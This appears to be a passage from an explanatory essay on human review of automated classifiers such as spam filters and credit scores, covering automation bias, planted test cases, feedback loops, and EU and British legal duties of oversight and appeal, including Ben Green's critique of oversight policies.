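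Suppose the filter's verdict is wrong on 200 of 1,000 deferred messages, and a reviewer working alone would catch 140 of those errors. If seeing the verdict first leads the reviewer to accept half of those 140, they catch only 70. A reviewer who decides before seeing the verdict would catch all 140, provided they don't change their answer afterwards. But deciding first takes longer, and never showing the verdict would also remove useful help, as the bird task suggests. The operator can show the verdict after the reviewer's first answer and record both answers. The first answers then show how accurate the reviewer is without the filter, which is the data needed for learning to defer.

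Operators can also plant cases whose correct answer they already know. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If one in 5,000 blocked messages is good, a spam reviewer who reads 200 a day would find a good one about every 25 working days. Adding four known good messages a day gives the reviewer something to find every day and adds 2% to the work.

Planted cases also measure how often reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer misses 5 of 20, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 49%. If they miss 50 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 19% to 32%. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted messages are just as hard to recognise. Obvious fakes will make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers who learn to spot the tests may be careful only with those. The operator must also keep the planted messages out of the training data,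 or the filter will learn that such mail is more common than it is.

### When a reviewer improves the result

A reviewer can correct the filter's errors but can also overturn its correct decisions, so the effect on the number of errors depends on which messages the reviewer sees. The 35% in the table is close to the share of errors in Peters' middle range (9 of 26), and the table's other figures are invented.

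| Messages reviewed | Filter wrong | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | Change in errors per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain messages | 35% | 80% | 10% | 215 fewer |
| All messages | 1% | 80% | 3% | 22 more |

Having people review every message makes the results worse, as in the earlier example where a reviewer overruled an accurate filter. A reviewer can still help with messages the filter usually gets right, but only if they almost never overturn a correct decision. That is possible when the reviewer has information the filter lacks, such as that the company ordered the goods on an invoice.

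Correcting a message's label improves later decisions only if the new label reaches the training data. The review also has to happen in time to help the recipient. If an invitation to a meeting tomorrow waits three days for review, the recipient misses the meeting whatever the reviewer decides, so the loss that Chow's rule assigns to a review should include the delay.

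## Legal duties of human oversight and appeal

Operators that send doubtful cases to people usually do so by choice, but European and British law requires human involvement in some kinds of decision. The rules apply to different parts of the feedback loop, and almost none of them cover ordinary spam filters.

### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union (EU) law, places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for use in listed fields, such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates.

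Article 15(4) of the Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn once they are on the market or in service. Their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later input, and must take appropriate measures against any loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*, online edition of the Act).

A program that screens job applications might learn from how well the people it recommends do in the job. If it also counts everyone it rejected as unsuitable, it is training on its own decisions, and Article 15(4) clearly applies. One-sided feedback, where the program learns only from the people it recommended, is a harder case because its decisions keep correct labels out of the data rather than adding wrong ones. A regulator could reasonably count that as an influence on the input, but the article's wording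 doesn't settle the question.

The supplier might also freeze the program and sell a new version every six months, trained on its customers' decisions. The same loop would then run more slowly, but the program arguably wouldn't "continue to learn". Article 10 still requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

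The Act doesn't require a random sample or any other specific remedy. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they could measure it on cases that the system's own decisions selected, which could make the figure too high. The Commission is supposed to encourage better measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and problems in putting it into practice.

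Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks, including false training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. It would apply if somebody flooded a high-risk system with misleading reports, as spammers do to filters. It is harder to call an honest applicant an attacker for adding words to a CV because the program favours them.

These rules may not cover programs like PredPol at all, though their feedback loop is well studied. The list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess how likely a particular person is to offend, but PredPol predicts where crime will happen, which doesn't clearly fit any entry.

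### Oversight and automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

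Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the pilots who obeyed the false engine alert already knew the right response. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of it, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how quickly they must finish. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that reviewers must catch.

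For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each reviewer accepts 30% of the system's wrong matches and they err independently, both will accept only 9%. But if reviewers err because they see the system's answer first, the second sees the same answer, and the figure could stay near 30%.

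### Duties that begin in 2027 and 2028

Neither duty applies yet. EU legislators planned to phase in the high-risk rules in August 2026 and August 2027, but postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

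Nobody can have enforced Articles 14 and 15 yet, or measured whether companies obey them. Guidance already exists, including a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

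A company might try to avoid this rule by having a classifier produce a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked it for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

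The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no effective right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so companies have to comply even if nobody complains.

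The judgment addresses automation bias better than a duty of awareness does, because its test is how heavily the final decision depends on the score. But the Court did not set a percentage. A bank that departs from the score in one case out of 1,000 is surely covered, but one that departs from it in one case out of five may not be.

In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced their result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The same year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company that had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and then failed to explain the rejections properly.

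Article 22 was still unchanged in June 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission had proposed amending it in a Digital Omnibus on data, separate from the one on AI. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, was still circulating compromise drafts on 21 May 2026.

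Supporters and opponents of the reform were both unhappy with the negotiations. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's removal of several proposed changes to the GDPR but still called for legislators to reject the whole package. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Barczentewicz complained that the Council was cutting back a needed reform and leaving more power with regulators who read the law too strictly.

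### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles and took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

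A British company can now make significant decisions about people automatically without relying on a contract, specific legal authority or consent. It must tell them about each decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. In effect, the law relies less on a person making the original decision and more on the affected person objecting to it. If people don't know how to object, or think it pointless, a human may never review the case.

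Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be more than token and should be timely and competent.

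Section 80 uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Suppose a program queues 1,000 verdicts, any of which an officer may reverse within a day, and no officer ever opens the queue. Those decisions would almost certainly count as automated under the ordinary test, but they might not under the intelligence services' test, because an officer could have reversed them.

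### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) regulates online intermediaries, including social networks. Article 20 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to provide a free complaints system for users whose posts they remove or make less visible, or whose accounts they suspend. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The original moderation decision can still be fully automated.

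Users can also complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so complaints can reveal posts wrongly left up as well as posts wrongly removed. Another article of the Act requires platforms to tell users when their posts have been made less visible, which partly addresses shadow banning. An author who knows about a restriction can contest it, and the outcome gives the platform a label it would otherwise lack.

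"Not solely" is a low standard. A company could meet it by having software recommend an answer to each complaint and an employee approve it within seconds. Automation bias does the most damage in this kind of review. People still usually handled appeals at Meta in 2026, according to the Financial Times, but little is known about how carefully they did so.

Enforcement has begun. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because their appeals process gave users no way to explain themselves or provide evidence. If that finding is right, human reviewers would have had little information that the classifier lacked.

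### Why a spam filter escapes

The European Commission has used spam filters as a standard example of minimal-risk AI. The table shows why each law does not cover them, and how a similar classifier would fall under it.

| Law | Why an ordinary spam filter falls outside | A similar classifier that falls inside |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Sorting email isn't a high-risk use | A program that filters job applications |
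| GDPR Article 22 and the new British articles | Losing a message rarely affects anyone as much as losing a loan | A credit score that banks nearly always follow |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Email goes to recipients the sender chose, so it isn't an online platform | A program that removes public posts |

Adding a spam filter to a regulated product wouldn't change how the AI Act treats the filter either, because the Omnibus clarifies that AI intended only for convenience, user assistance or automation isn't a safety component.

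The GDPR leaves more room for argument. Murenin, whose domain Gmail almost completely blocked, could claim that this affected him significantly, but the GDPR's own examples, automatic refusal of credit and automatic rejection of job applicants, are more serious. Somebody whose provider automatically closed their account would have a stronger case, because they could lose years of correspondence and access to other services.

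### Green's case against relying on oversight

Most of these laws assume that a person who reviews an algorithm's decisions will improve them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two main flaws.

People mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. They defer to wrong recommendations and overrule correct ones, and Green found little evidence that explanations or training solve the problem. This is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

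The second flaw is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unjust algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the vendor and the managers who bought the system. The official may have had two minutes per case and no information beyond the algorithm's score.

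Green made a similar point about Gmail to the Financial Times, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He said that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging whether Google should ban an account. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight "as a panacea".

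Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Suppose an agency wants a program to decide benefit claims, with staff checking each result. In a trial on 1,000 old claims, the program gets 100 wrong. Staff correct 30 of those errors but wrongly reverse 45 of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 115 errors. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not call this arrangement a safeguard. Under Article 14 it might well be acceptable, as long as staff understood the program, could override it and knew about automation bias.

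A trial of this kind requires the agency to know the right answers to the old claims, but because feedback is one-sided, nobody may ever have checked the ones it refused. Staff also tend to be more alert in a trial than after a year of routine approvals, so the agency would have to repeat the test. The proposal is also designed for governments, which answer to voters, whereas a private email provider has no obvious public body to approve its filter.

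### Reasons to keep the duties anyway

Green doesn't argue that algorithms should run without people, and his criticism applies less to appeals than to routine review. Routine reviewers must spot errors with roughly the information the classifier had, while an appeal can bring in new information. A rejected borrower can show that the unpaid debt on her record belongs to somebody else with the same name, which a reviewer could not have discovered by studying the score.

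The power to stop the system is useful even if reviewers are poor judges of single cases. They may not notice one misfiled invoice, but they can see that a filter has blocked every invoice since Tuesday.

Legal duties can also reduce the competitive pressure to cut reviewers, because they bind every company in the market. The AI Act's oversight rules do this only partly, because they don't set a review rate. The right to contest a decision does more, since a company bound by it can't halve the number of appeals it hears after a batch that uncovered few mistakes. The company therefore keeps receiving some human verdicts on its classifier, though only for decisions that people appeal.
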